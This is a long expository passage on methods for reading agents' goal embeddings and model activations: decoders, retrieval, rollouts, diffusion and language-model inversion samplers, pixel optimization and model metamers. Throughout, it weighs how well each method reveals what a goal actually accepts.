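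Taking more samples doesn't help here, because a decoder that outputs the average returns the same picture for the same vector every time.

If each of Director's codes had a fixed meaning, such as "near the purple wall" for the third option in the second row, an inspector could compile a dictionary and read goals without pictures. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. A codebook is a learned list of vectors from which a network has to choose when it represents an observation. In Crafter, they found that the codes had inconsistent meanings, that nothing guaranteed a unique meaning for each code, and that using codes did little to separate concepts. Director's goal codes are constructed differently, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it gives no reason to expect codes to be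 readable just because they are discrete.

### Decoders added after training

RIG, LEAP and Director all train their representations to reconstruct pixels, which pushes the encoder to keep anything that takes up space in the image, such as the lamp. Many recent world models learn to predict the vector of a future image instead of the image itself, so nothing forces the vector to retain every visible detail. Their developers add a decoder afterwards.

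*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor on the output of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. A separate decoder learns to turn the same output into pictures, but neither the predictor nor the planner uses the decoder. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the robot model V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the vectors that would follow from an arm's actions, and a decoder trained on the frozen encoder's vectors lets people view those predictions. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), trains its encoder from raw pixels without a reconstruction target and also uses its decoder only for visualization.

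All three systems plan toward the encoding of a goal image. The engineer already has that image, so the decoder is mainly useful for seeing what the model predicts, such as a cup drifting out of place over several predicted steps. Decoding the goal would also be informative, because if the lamp is off in the engineer's photograph but on in the decoded picture, either the vector has lost the lamp's state or the decoder can't recover it.

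A matching lamp is less informative, because the decoder may have learned to draw it from its training images. Two engineers could train decoders for the same frozen encoder, one on daytime recordings and the other on nighttime recordings. If the encoder discards the lamp, the first decoder might draw it switched off and the second might draw it switched on for the same goal embedding, though the agent would behave identically in both cases. The illustrations from Director therefore make decoded goals look more informative than they are for newer agents, whose vectors don't have to support a reconstruction of the scene as Director's did.

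### Looking up the nearest state

Retrieval can't invent an object such as a lamp, because it returns only states that somebody recorded or listed. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used retrieval to display the subgoals of an agent that learns from existing recordings. The agent's high-level policy outputs a subgoal as a vector of ten numbers, and a low-level policy takes that vector and chooses actions to reach the subgoal.

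One of Park and colleagues' test environments is Procgen Maze, where the agent sees the maze as an image and each subgoal lies three steps ahead. To display a subgoal, which is a vector of ten numbers, they mark the maze positions whose vectors are closest to it in straight-line distance. The marked positions were sensible waypoints to the final goal. This method suits mazes well because they have few enough positions to compare them all.

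The lookup also requires the agent's current state, because HIQL's encoder receives that state along with the subgoal. The encoders that Lei and colleagues describe do not. The HIQL researchers found that including the state improved performance, and they suggest that the low-level policy often needs only the subgoal's relative position. If so, the same ten numbers might mean "three cells to the left" wherever the agent stands, and someone who saved the vector but not the agent's position could not tell which cell it referred to.

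### A goal between two doors

Every vector has a nearest neighbor, even a vector that matches nothing. Suppose a robot has to leave a room that has one door on the left and another on the right. In the recordings, 60% of the successful runs go through the left door, whose vector is (−1, 0), and 40% through the right door, whose vector is (1, 0). A policy learns to output a subgoal by minimizing its squared distance to these examples:

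0.6‖μ − (−1, 0)‖² + 0.4‖μ − (1, 0)‖²

The minimum is the weighted average, μ = (−0.2, 0). Suppose there is only wall between the doors, so no reachable state has a vector near that point. With a tolerance of 0.1, the accepted set is empty. Retrieval still returns the left door, because it is 0.8 away and the right door is 1.2 away. The inspector sees a photograph of an open door and approves a goal that no state satisfies. Printing the distance beside the photograph would show that the door is outside the tolerance.

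Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, prove that HIQL's high-level policy is prone to this error. The policy is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak. HIQL fits it to recorded subgoals and gives more weight to those that made more progress. When the curve's width is fixed, the best fit puts the peak at the weighted average of the recorded vectors, as in the two-door calculation. If that average falls in an unreachable region, the policy assigns some probability to unreachable subgoals no matter how much data it has. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens. In a learned space of ten numbers, the average of the two doors' vectors could also happen to match a third place that the robot can reach.

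To fix this, they replace the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a bell curve into a distribution that can have several peaks. Their test mazes include portals that send the agent to a random exit, so similar runs end up in different places. Changing only the Gaussian raised the success rate from 11.7% to 48.8% in one portal maze, and from 70.0% to 97.3% in a maze that required combining short recordings. We would expect gains this large if averaging had been sending the agent toward walls, but a more flexible policy could also help for other reasons.

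The full system did much worse than HIQL with a simulated humanoid, scoring 49.5% against HIQL's 89% in a medium maze and 7.7% against 49% in a large one. Bao and colleagues suggest that the humanoid can't physically reach many of the subgoals their flow proposes, whereas a Gaussian picks the safest option. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their theorem, in which the Gaussian produces an average of the options.

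For one starting state and one final goal, they also encode every feasible position in the maze as a possible subgoal and color it by how likely the policy is to choose it. HIQL's map is diffuse, while the flow's map has distinct bright regions along the corridors. The maps cover only feasible positions and leave the walls gray, so they can't show probability assigned to vectors that match no feasible position, which is the failure the theorem describes. They show which subgoals the policy tends to propose, but not which states would satisfy a given subgoal. To show that, someone could color each position by its latent distance to a single goal embedding, much as LEAP colors goals by how reachable they seem. In a maze, this would display the whole accepted set at any tolerance.

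### Running the agent

Another way to read a goal embedding is to give it to the policy and see where the agent ends up. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) did this systematically in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*. They first trained an encoder on 256 or 512 images with answers to simple comparisons, such as which of two images shows the door open wider. The encoder learned from these answers to store each factor, such as door angle, lighting or an object's position, in its own part of the vector. The user then chose which factors the goals should include. The reward ignored the other factors, to the extent that the encoder had separated them, so this choice acted as the kind of mask that Director lacks.

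Their method discards the image generator after this stage, so it can't decode a goal into an image. To find out what the goals meant, they varied the two goal numbers for an object's position over a grid, ran the trained policy from the same starting position for each combination, and compared the goal numbers with the object's final position. Changing one number moved the object's destination sideways, and changing the other moved it forward or back. The correlation between goal numbers and final positions was higher than for SkewFit, an earlier agent whose encoder had no such labels, even though they used whichever of SkewFit's numbers best tracked the object.

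An agent can have a high correlation without reaching its goals. The correlation would be 1 even if every object stopped exactly 10 centimeters to the left of its target, or moved exactly half the intended distance, because it measures how consistently the outcome changes with the goal numbers. It also covers only the recorded quantities, so a correlation for the object's position contains no information about the lamp.

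More fundamentally, the final state depends on the policy's competence as well as its goal. In LEAP's puck task, methods without a planner typically brought the hand close to its target but did much worse at moving the puck. Someone who watched only those runs might conclude that the goal specified only the hand's position, when it also specified the puck's. LEAP's own policy also performed poorly when it pursued the final goal by itself, but did much better when the planner gave it three subgoals on the way to the same goal.

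Measuring the latent distance at the end of each run helps to separate the two explanations:

| Where the run ends | Scene is what the designer wanted | Scene is not what the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Within the tolerance | Goal and policy both worked in this run | The goal accepts an unintended state |
| Outside the tolerance | The goal rejects an intended state | The policy fell short, so the run reveals little about the goal |

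Rollouts in the lower right cell are the least useful for reading goals, and a weak policy will put most of its runs there. A strong policy's rollouts can also miss accepted states, because the policy may reach the same convenient part of the accepted set every time, like the policy that never touches the light switch. Varying the lamp's initial state across runs would expose that case.

One run per goal is also too few when the world is unpredictable. Bao and colleagues reset their simulator to recorded states and replayed the same actions repeatedly. Replays of ordinary stretches ended within 0.02 units of the same place, but replays that passed through a portal scattered by about 15 units. A single rollout through a portal would show only one exit, which could be mistaken for part of the goal.

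### What a chosen episode can establish

A retrieved state within the tolerance proves that the goal accepts that state, and a rollout proves that the agent can end where it did. A decoded picture proves less without a membership check, because it may show a scene that the goal rejects or that could never occur. One checked example that the designer would reject is enough to fail a goal, however the researchers found it.

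Single cases are also useful for investigating a particular failure. Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded goals could help people audit failures, and could help them intervene if they monitor the goals as the manager sets them. If a robot has driven into a wall, an investigator wants to see the goal from that run. A decoded picture of the wall would be a strong lead even if the decoder got the lighting wrong.

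Approving a goal in advance requires knowing how often the decoded pictures are right. Researchers naturally print episodes that readers can follow. Suppose a decoded goal matches what the agent then does in only 30% of episodes, and a researcher looks through 20 of them for a good illustration. The chance of finding at least one match is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. At a match rate of 10%, it is still 88%. An unreliable method is therefore almost as likely as a reliable one to produce a clear figure.

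Choosing the episodes at random before looking at them would remove this bias, but a figure has room for only a few. If three random episodes all looked right, up to 63% of all episodes could still look wrong, at 95% confidence.

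## Sampling experiments: examples checked against the model

A researcher can generate hundreds of examples for one vector, rather than printing a few chosen pictures, and run each example back through the network that produced the vector. The main experiments of this kind study activations of image and language models, not the goals of agents. The same procedure can be used for goals, because anyone with a copy of an agent's encoder can encode a proposed state and measure its latent distance from the goal. However, the success rates from these experiments can't be assumed for agents, because they depend on the encoder, the generator's training data and the cut-off for a match. An agent's reward or planner may also compare vectors differently.

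### Correctness and coverage

A sample might contain 25 pictures of the room, all showing the block in the center and the lamp on, with the arm over a different cell in each. All 25 pass the membership check, so their correctness is perfect, but they cover only half of the 50 accepted states. Coverage is harder to measure than correctness because it depends on accepted states missing from the sample.

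In the room, a computer can easily get good coverage by picking states at random from all 1,250 and keeping those that pass the check. Only 4% pass, so each accepted state takes about 25 draws, but states with the lamp off turn up as often as states with it on. With camera images, random pixels would almost never match, so researchers train a generator to propose likely matches, and its biases affect which matches appear.

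### Many images for one vector

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built such a generator for images. Their system, RCDM, is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training it receives a noisy image together with the vector of the clean image, and it has to predict the noise. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which used RCDM to inspect a later encoder, writes the quantity to minimize as

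‖h(x + n, f(x)) − n‖

where x is the image, n is the noise, f is the encoder and h is the diffusion model. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the chosen vector as a guide. Different starting noise leads to different images for the same vector.

Sampling from a diffusion model avoids the blending of decoders trained to output an average. If the lamp was on in 95% of the relevant training images, an ideal diffusion model draws it fully lit in 95% of its samples and dark in the other 5%. Each sample shows the arm over one cell, instead of faintly over all 25.

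Bordes and colleagues tested whether generated images matched their vectors, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They generated images from each photograph's vector, encoded those images, and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their vectors were to each generated image's vector. The original photograph's average rank, where 1 is the closest, was between 1.00 and 1.16 for self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, and 5.65 for an encoder trained on labels. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the original always comes first, was 0.97 to 0.99 for the self-supervised encoders and 0.69 for the label-trained encoder.

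Ranks are a rough substitute for a membership check, since a generated image can be closest to the right photograph and still fall outside an agent's tolerance. They also depend on how crowded the latent space is. Bordes and colleagues suggest that training on labels packs images of the same class closely together, so a small error is enough to change the ranks. They also measured distances for two of the self-supervised encoders, and the generated images were closer to the target vector than any photograph that could be retrieved from ImageNet's training set.

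### What variation and agreement mean

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* treats features shared across the samples as information the vector contains, and features that vary as information it lacks.

Bordes and colleagues generated samples from two vectors in the same network and found large differences. A self-supervised encoder usually has a main part, the backbone, and a small network on top, the projector, which engineers discard after training. Samples generated from a backbone vector kept the pose and size of the animal in the photograph, while those from a projector vector varied much more. If an agent used the backbone vector as its goal, an inspector who sampled from the projector vector would therefore see a much looser goal than the agent had.

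The training method was also a poor guide to what the vectors contained. The backbone samples reflected whether a photograph was in grayscale, how large the object was and what colors the background had, even though training pushed the encoders to give the same vector to a photograph and its altered copies, such as a grayscale version.

The rule is much more reliable when samples differ than when they agree. If two samples pass the membership check, one with the lamp on and one with it off, both settings are compatible with the goal. If every sample shows the lamp on, the vector may require that, or the generator's training data may have included few lamps that were off. The inspector can test this by switching the lamp off, photographing the room and encoding the photograph. If this photograph also passes, the vector does not require the lamp to be on.

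Variation among the samples can also mislead if nobody checks them, because a generator can fail to use information that the vector contains. Bordes and colleagues gave their encoder simplified street scenes that show each type of object as a flat patch of color and look nothing like ImageNet photographs. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reproduced the scenes poorly. One trained on such scenes, with the same frozen encoder, reproduced them almost exactly, so the vectors did contain the details. For a robot, it would make sense to train the generator on the robot's own surroundings, because otherwise its goals may look less specific than they are.

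Bordes and colleagues also generated images from vectors partway between the vectors of two photographs, and the results were recognizable mixtures of both. Protopapa and colleagues used a similar vector, the average of several demonstrations, as a goal. A recognizable picture doesn't prove that any scene matches such an average, but encoding the picture and comparing the result with the average shows whether that picture does.

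### Generating text and checking its distance

Huang and colleagues use the same approach for text in InversionView. They train a decoder, a small language model, to reproduce an input from its activation. They then sample many inputs from the decoder and run each one through the original model to check whether its activation is within ε of the target.

Because the decoder learns to recover the exact source, its samples tend to stay too close to that source. Huang and colleagues spread them out by adding random noise to the activation and by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common. At temperature T, a choice with probability p gets a new probability proportional to

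p^(1/T)

Suppose a decoder describes the room in words and, at the ordinary temperature of 1, says the lamp is "off" in one of every thousand samples. A set of 300 samples would probably miss it. At temperature 2, the decoder would write "off" in about 3% of samples, and the chance of missing it in 300 samples would be less than one in ten thousand. But a choice with zero probability still has zero probability at any temperature.

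Higher temperatures also produce more inputs that don't match, but the distance check can identify these. The remaining sample is still uneven, because noise and temperature both change how often each kind of input appears. Huang and colleagues also select which examples to display so that, where possible, 60% to 80% of them are in the accepted set. The proportions on the screen are therefore a poor guide to the proportions in the set.

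One experiment used a small model trained to count letters. Given the string "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v, the letter after the bar, appears eight times before it. The model was right on 99.53% of test strings. Distance between activations was measured as the straight-line distance divided by the length of the target activation, and ε was set to 0.1.

Activations for a string containing three g's were examined at three points in the model. At the earliest point, every accepted example had g as the letter to be counted, but strings with three g's and strings with four were both close to the target. One processing step later, only strings with three g's remained within the tolerance. In the next layer, the accepted strings still had a count of three, but the letter could now be a c or an m, so the activation retained the count needed for the answer but had largely lost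 the letter's identity.

They then tested whether the model used this information by replacing activations with those from a string that differed by one letter and measuring how the answer changed. Replacing either of the two activations on the path they had identified was enough to produce the whole effect. Their readings of 26 components of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, also agreed with an earlier team's analysis in all but three cases.

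Huang and colleagues give several reasons to believe that their samples represent the whole accepted set. One is that a decoder would score badly in training if it left out a whole group of inputs. This argument only applies to groups that appear in the training data, and the penalty is small for rare ones. If 0.1% of the training scenes have the lamp off, for example, ignoring them would barely worsen the decoder's score.

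Enumerating every input gives stronger evidence than sampling, and they did this to check coverage in one of their tasks. It is possible when there are few inputs, as in their addition task, which has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. There is no comparable list of the images a robot's camera could produce, although someone could enumerate the states of a simplified simulation with a few named variables. They also wrote inputs that broke the pattern they thought they saw in the samples, and all of these counterexamples fell outside the accepted set. Switching off the lamp and encoding the new photograph would be the same kind of test.

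### Training a generator to match the vector

InversionView's decoder learns to reproduce a source text, so finding other close matches is a side effect. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train for the match itself. Their generator, called a MAEM, starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the language model they want to inspect. It receives a vector and writes a short text. After learning from pairs of vectors and texts, it goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

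s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

The generator's reward for a text x is the highest cosine similarity, across all tokens t, between the target vector v and the original model's activation h_t(x). A token is a word or part of a word. The original model stays frozen, so the generator can raise its reward only by writing different text. An agent rewarded for how closely its state matches a goal embedding learns in a similar way, and neither reward encourages variety.

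De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the MAEM with corpus search, which returned the best-matching passage from 10 million tokens of web text. On 400 activations, the MAEM's average cosine was 0.80 with a single generated text and 0.87 with the best of 64, while corpus search reached 0.60. In a separate test on 486 activations, the MAEM scored 0.76 with one text and 0.85 with the best of 64, and corpus search scored 0.57. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 to the corpus search score. If that rate continued, which is far from certain, corpus search would need about 175 times as much text to match a single generated text.

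Although the MAEM was trained only on English web text, it also beat corpus search in 12 of 21 other languages and subject areas, even when the search used text from the same area. It lost in seven, and two results were inconclusive. The largest losses were in Isabelle and Lean, languages for writing computer-checked proofs, where 38% and 31% of the target passages appeared word for word in the collection. Retrieval may therefore be a good choice for a robot that repeatedly sees the same few scenes.

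These averages don't show how many texts count as matches, because the test had no cut-off. An agent that required a cosine of 0.9 would reject a text that scored 0.87. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did use a cut-off when they tested features, which are directions that a separate network extracted from the model's activations. A feature fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. With eight texts per feature, at least one made the feature fire 89% of the time. But 6.5% of the 512 features did not fire for any of 64 texts.

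Most of the failures were among rare features. In a larger sample of about 2,000, the MAEM also did badly on features that depend on text structure. With eight attempts, it failed on 38% of features related to templates and 25% of those related to lists and tables, but on only 1.6% of those related to a topic.

Matching texts existed for the features that failed, which fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens. The MAEM instead wrote coherent text about something related. For a goal embedding, a generator's failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that no state satisfies the goal. A plausible example may also show a neighboring goal, which an inspector would miss without a membership check. Extra training on the failed features didn't solve the problem, and one attempt fixed 26 features but broke 304.

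### Details that the check doesn't verify

A text can pass a check on its activations even if the detail the reader cares about is wrong. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took activations from questions that depend on an unstated fact and gave them to the MAEM. One question asked where the capital of the largest island nation is, without naming Indonesia. Seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Indonesia, but the cosine was highest at the word "at" near the end of each text and close to zero at "Indonesia." A natural language autoencoder, a system that describes vectors in words, guessed Australia or New Zealand and reached similar cosines, so the cosine could not be used to tell the right country from the wrong ones.

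Another question referred to Brazil only as the country most famous for Carnival. Seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Jamaica. A reader who assumed that shared content reflects the vector would have concluded that the activation contained Jamaica.

The MAEM was still informative on average. Across 92 such questions, at least one of its eight texts contained the missing fact 50.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% for corpus search. It did better on steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output. A judge shown eight texts picked the right concept out of ten 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's texts and 61.4% of the time with texts from corpus search.

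An agent's latent distance usually compares whole vectors instead of picking the best token, so a single word like "at" can't determine the result. But the comparison can still miss small details, such as a lamp that shifts the vector by less than ε.

### Close matches with little variety

The MAEM's texts match their targets better than passages retrieved by corpus search do, but they are more alike. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a group contains. For eight texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 8 if they have nothing in common. The MAEM's texts scored 2.2, and the retrieved passages scored 2.9.

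To measure the effect on coverage, they compared each feature's eight texts with other passages known to activate it strongly. For each passage, they found the most similar of the eight texts, then subtracted the similarity expected from an unrelated feature's texts. They also had a language model write a description of each feature from 16 examples. A judge then used the description to predict which unseen passages would activate the feature.

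| Measure | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the target, 400 activations | 0.80 (one text), 0.87 (best of 64) | 0.60 |
| Distinct texts among eight | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Similarity to other passages that activate the feature, above baseline | 0.108 | 0.143 |
| Firing passages that the description accepted | 38% | 71% |
| Other passages that the description rejected | 99% | 91% |

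Descriptions based on the MAEM's texts were usually right when they accepted a passage, but they missed most of the passages that activated the feature. One feature responds to reports of scientific findings, with words such as "revealed" and "detected." The MAEM's texts were nearly all about an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds, so the description covered only that template. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature as a case in which corpus search clearly did better. The MAEM's best text still activated the feature more strongly than any passage in the corpus, so the MAEM's texts were too narrow rather than incorrect.

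This error is dangerous for goals because it makes a goal look stricter than it is. For example, if every picture happens to show the lamp on, the goal can seem to require the lamp to be on when it doesn't.

The size of the gap is less certain. The test passages and the retrieved examples both came from web text, which favored corpus search. The retrieved examples were also longer, with about 1,021 tokens per feature against 545 for the generated texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't run the reverse test, in which descriptions would be used to identify generated texts.

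They point out that their reward doesn't encourage diversity and suggest that adding an objective for it may help. They didn't train a MAEM with one, but two of their other experiments give some idea of the difficulty. In one, they picked the 16 most varied texts out of 64 instead of the 16 strongest. The resulting descriptions accepted only about 40% of the firing passages, up from 38%. Selection can't help much if all 64 texts illustrate the same part of the feature's range, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was the reason.

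In the other, a version trained further on rare features scored 4.2 for diversity, but its texts' similarity to other activating passages fell to 0.075. The texts varied more because they were less related to the target. A useful diversity objective would therefore have to reward differences only among texts that still match the target. For a robot, it would also have to measure differences relevant to the goal, because a reward for visual variety might produce many arm positions and camera angles without ever changing the lamp.

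### How the collection affects retrieval

Retrieved passages were more varied in these tests, but their variety is limited by the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this limit can be. They studied BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. For one of these numbers, which they call a neuron, they looked up the sentences that gave it the highest values.

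In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they showed characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who searched only one collection would have found a clear pattern and probably accepted it as the neuron's meaning.

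This neuron was typical. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, mixed with sets from random directions and random selections of sentences, without knowing which was which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random selections. Across four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions produced patterns 82% of the time, so a clear theme among retrieved examples is not evidence that a vector has a single meaning.

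Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's latent space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences with the highest values often come from one cluster. People also tend to see patterns that may not be there, and some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

A goal embedding should be less prone to this illusion than a single neuron, because it sets a target for every number in the vector, while a high value for neuron 221 leaves the other 767 numbers free. A tolerance would also help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from two collections, the ranges of their activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a strict cut-off could have excluded the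 weaker group.

But where the ranges overlap, both patterns can be valid, and searching one collection would reveal only one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. For a robot, these should differ in the conditions that matter to the designer, such as whether the lamp is on, since more photographs taken under the same conditions would miss the same pattern.

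### Topics mentioned and topics pursued

One of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' experiments bears more closely on reading a goal. They had the language model write a neutral sentence under different prompts. One prompt only mentioned a topic, such as citrus fruits, in parentheses, while another told the model to focus on the topic as it wrote. They then gave the MAEM the activation from the period at the end of the sentence and checked whether any of its eight texts named the topic.

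The texts named 57.1% of topics when the prompt mentioned them and 23.8% when it instructed the model to focus on them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the MAEM may pick up a concept that the prompt makes prominent instead of the model's goal. If so, an inspector could mistake something in an agent's context for its goal, or overlook a goal that is less prominent than the rest of the context.

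The evidence is weak because there were only 21 topics, and the percentages correspond to 12 and 5 of them. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% to 14% of the time, depending on how many topics appeared in both groups. The model may also have represented its focus somewhere other than at the final period, or may not have followed the instruction.

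With a goal embedding, an inspector at least knows which vector contains the goal. But the encoder may emphasize parts of the goal photograph that the designer doesn't care about, such as the robot arm, and the samples may reproduce those parts most faithfully. An inspector could test this by photographing several goals against the same background, then the same goal against several backgrounds. If the samples change with the background but not with the goal, they are a poor guide to what the designer asked for.

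## Inputs optimized to match a vector, and what viewers learn from them

Input optimization can work without a trained generator, which tends to produce images like those it learned from. It adjusts an image's pixels until the encoder maps the image to the target vector, so it can find matches that no camera has recorded. But many of these matches look like noise, and in most tests people learned less from optimized images than from ordinary photographs. As with sampling, most of the evidence comes from image networks rather than from the goals of agents.

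### Adjusting the pixels step by step

The search needs a loss, a number that gets smaller as the match improves. One choice is

L(x) = ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖

which is the distance between the image's vector and the target, divided by the target's length. To learn what a particular agent accepts, an inspector should use that agent's own latent distance instead.

The search usually starts from random noise. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The encoder stays fixed. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) took 24,000 such steps for each image in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

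Suppose an encoder adds up the brightness of two pixels, and the target is 1. If the pixels start at 0.1 and 0.5, each step of the search brightens both equally, because both have the same effect on the sum. The search ends at 0.3 and 0.7, or at 0.7 and 0.3 if the starting values are swapped. The encoder's output doesn't depend on the difference between the pixels, so the search never changes that difference.

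If a linear encoder turns 12,288 numbers into 1,024, the search can change the image in only 1,024 directions. The starting noise remains along the other 11,264. Real encoders aren't linear, but this helps explain why an image can match the target closely and still look like static.

It also makes the starting image useful. An engineer could start from a photograph of the room with the block in a corner and the lamp off. If the lamp doesn't affect the embedding, changing it won't improve the match, so the search may end with an accepted image in which the lamp is still off. A decoder trained on rooms with lit lamps would not produce that image.

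### Matching a vector and maximizing one unit

Most research on optimized images uses a related method, activation maximization, which searches for an image that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. A unit here is a single output or the average of a group of related outputs. Researchers call the resulting image a feature visualization.

Maximizing a unit differs from matching a goal. Suppose the room's encoder outputs the block's row and column, each from 1 to 5, and the goal is the center cell, (3, 3). Matching the goal vector puts the block in the center. Maximizing the row output can put it in any column of row 5, and none of those cells match the goal.

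In a real network, raising one unit can also raise others. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested images that an earlier method, MACO, had made by maximizing the units for particular object classes. ResNet50, a standard image network, assigned only 29% of the images made from its own units to the intended class. A search that matched all the class outputs would not have this problem. Findings about feature visualizations are therefore indirectly relevant to goals, as evidence about what people can learn from optimized images.

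### What a prior adds and hides

To make the results look more natural, researchers add a regularizer, a penalty R(x) on unnatural images, and minimize

L(x) + λR(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages speckle. Other methods blur the image during the search, or require it to keep working after small shifts and rotations. A generative prior is more restrictive. The search adjusts the input of a trained generator instead of the pixels, so it can return only what the generator can draw.

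Optimizing with a penalty means trading off the match against the penalty, and Feather and colleagues found that images made with regularizers tended to match their targets less well. With their strongest smoothness penalty at one early layer, only 2 of 400 images met their criteria for a successful match.

A prior can also hide accepted states. Suppose the encoder ignores the lamp, and R(x) is the negative logarithm of how common an image is in the training data. If the lamp is on in 95% of otherwise identical images, the penalty is 0.05 with the lamp on and 3.00 with it off. Both images match the goal perfectly, so a successful search always returns the lit lamp. Sampling is better in this respect, because an ideal diffusion model would show the lamp off 5% of the time.

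When the goal does depend on the lamp, a strong prior can even produce a wrong answer. Say the goal requires the lamp to be off, a lit lamp adds 1 to the loss, and λ is 1. The total loss is 1.05 with the lamp lit and 3.00 with it dark, so the search returns an image that doesn't satisfy the goal. Encoding the image would expose this error, but it wouldn't reveal the states that satisfy the goal and that the search missed because of the prior.

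Görgün and colleagues point out that when a picture is made with a generative prior, nobody can tell which parts come from the network and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern that hand-made regularizers may introduce their own biases. Removing the prior brings the noise back, so an inspector has to choose between pictures that are hard to read and pictures that partly reflect someone's assumptions about what is natural.

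### Searching for states that matter to an agent

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried optimizing pixels for agents that play Atari games, but the results were noisy and looked nothing like valid game screens, even with the usual regularizers. So they trained a generator on 10,000 frames from each agent's own play and searched the generator's 100-dimensional latent space.

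An ordinary variational autoencoder tends to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong. Rupprecht and colleagues gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions, and also trained the generator so that the agent would respond to a reconstruction as it did to the original. They tested this by having the agents play from reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent's average score was 14 with real frames, −8 with an ordinary autoencoder and 14 with their generator. In Q\*bert, the average score fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with their generator, so the generator still lost details that mattered in that game.

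The search then minimized

E = T + αR

where T measures how far a state is from what the user wants to find, and R keeps the search among vectors that the generator decodes well. Rupprecht and colleagues looked for states in which the agent expected a very low reward, for example, or strongly preferred one action. Using latent distance as T would adapt the method to goal embeddings.

In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, researchers searched for states in which the agent placed a high value on a particular action. Many of the resulting pictures showed very little oxygen, whichever action the search targeted, although going up was the only sensible response. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface. The researchers then watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

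They also trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. When they searched for states in which the car predicted a low reward, the pictures showed other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with pedestrians. They suspected the car hadn't learned to treat pedestrians as a danger. In a second simulation, where pedestrians looked at their phones and walked into the road, the car ran them over.

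The missing pedestrians were weaker evidence than the low oxygen. If the generator had learned only from examples of careful pedestrians, it may rarely have drawn anyone in front of the car, whatever the agent expected. The second simulation settled whether the agent's expectations explained their absence.

The generator produced new scenes. About 73% of its samples differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. Newer methods for image networks search inside diffusion models, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two that adjust the model's prompt. It criticizes both because a prompt can't capture everything in an image, so the search may miss what a unit responds to.

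A planner searches for a close match as well, but by choosing actions instead of pixels.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Feather and colleagues matched whole layers of activations, so their experiments are the closest to matching a goal embedding. They call the resulting inputs model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They started each metamer from noise and kept it only if its activations matched those of a natural image far better than chance and the network gave both inputs the same label.

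The metamers came from 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as dogs, chairs and airplanes. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked a category. In the main experiments, 22 people judged metamers from five standard networks, and 21 judged those from five networks trained on larger datasets.

| Image shown | How well people recognized it |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | About 89% or better |
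| Metamer from an early layer | Usually as well as the original, which it closely resembled |
| Metamer from a later layer | Less and less well with depth |
| Metamer from the last layers | Close to guessing, which would give 6% |

The networks recognized their own metamers about as well as the original photographs. Many agents use encoders trained without labels, and metamers from the final layers of these encoders were also nearly unrecognizable to people. With speech, too, people recognized fewer words as the metamers came from later layers, and those from the last layers sounded like noise.

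Images in which a person sees nothing can therefore match a late-layer goal embedding. A camera would never record most of these images, so an unconstrained search may find only matches that don't matter.

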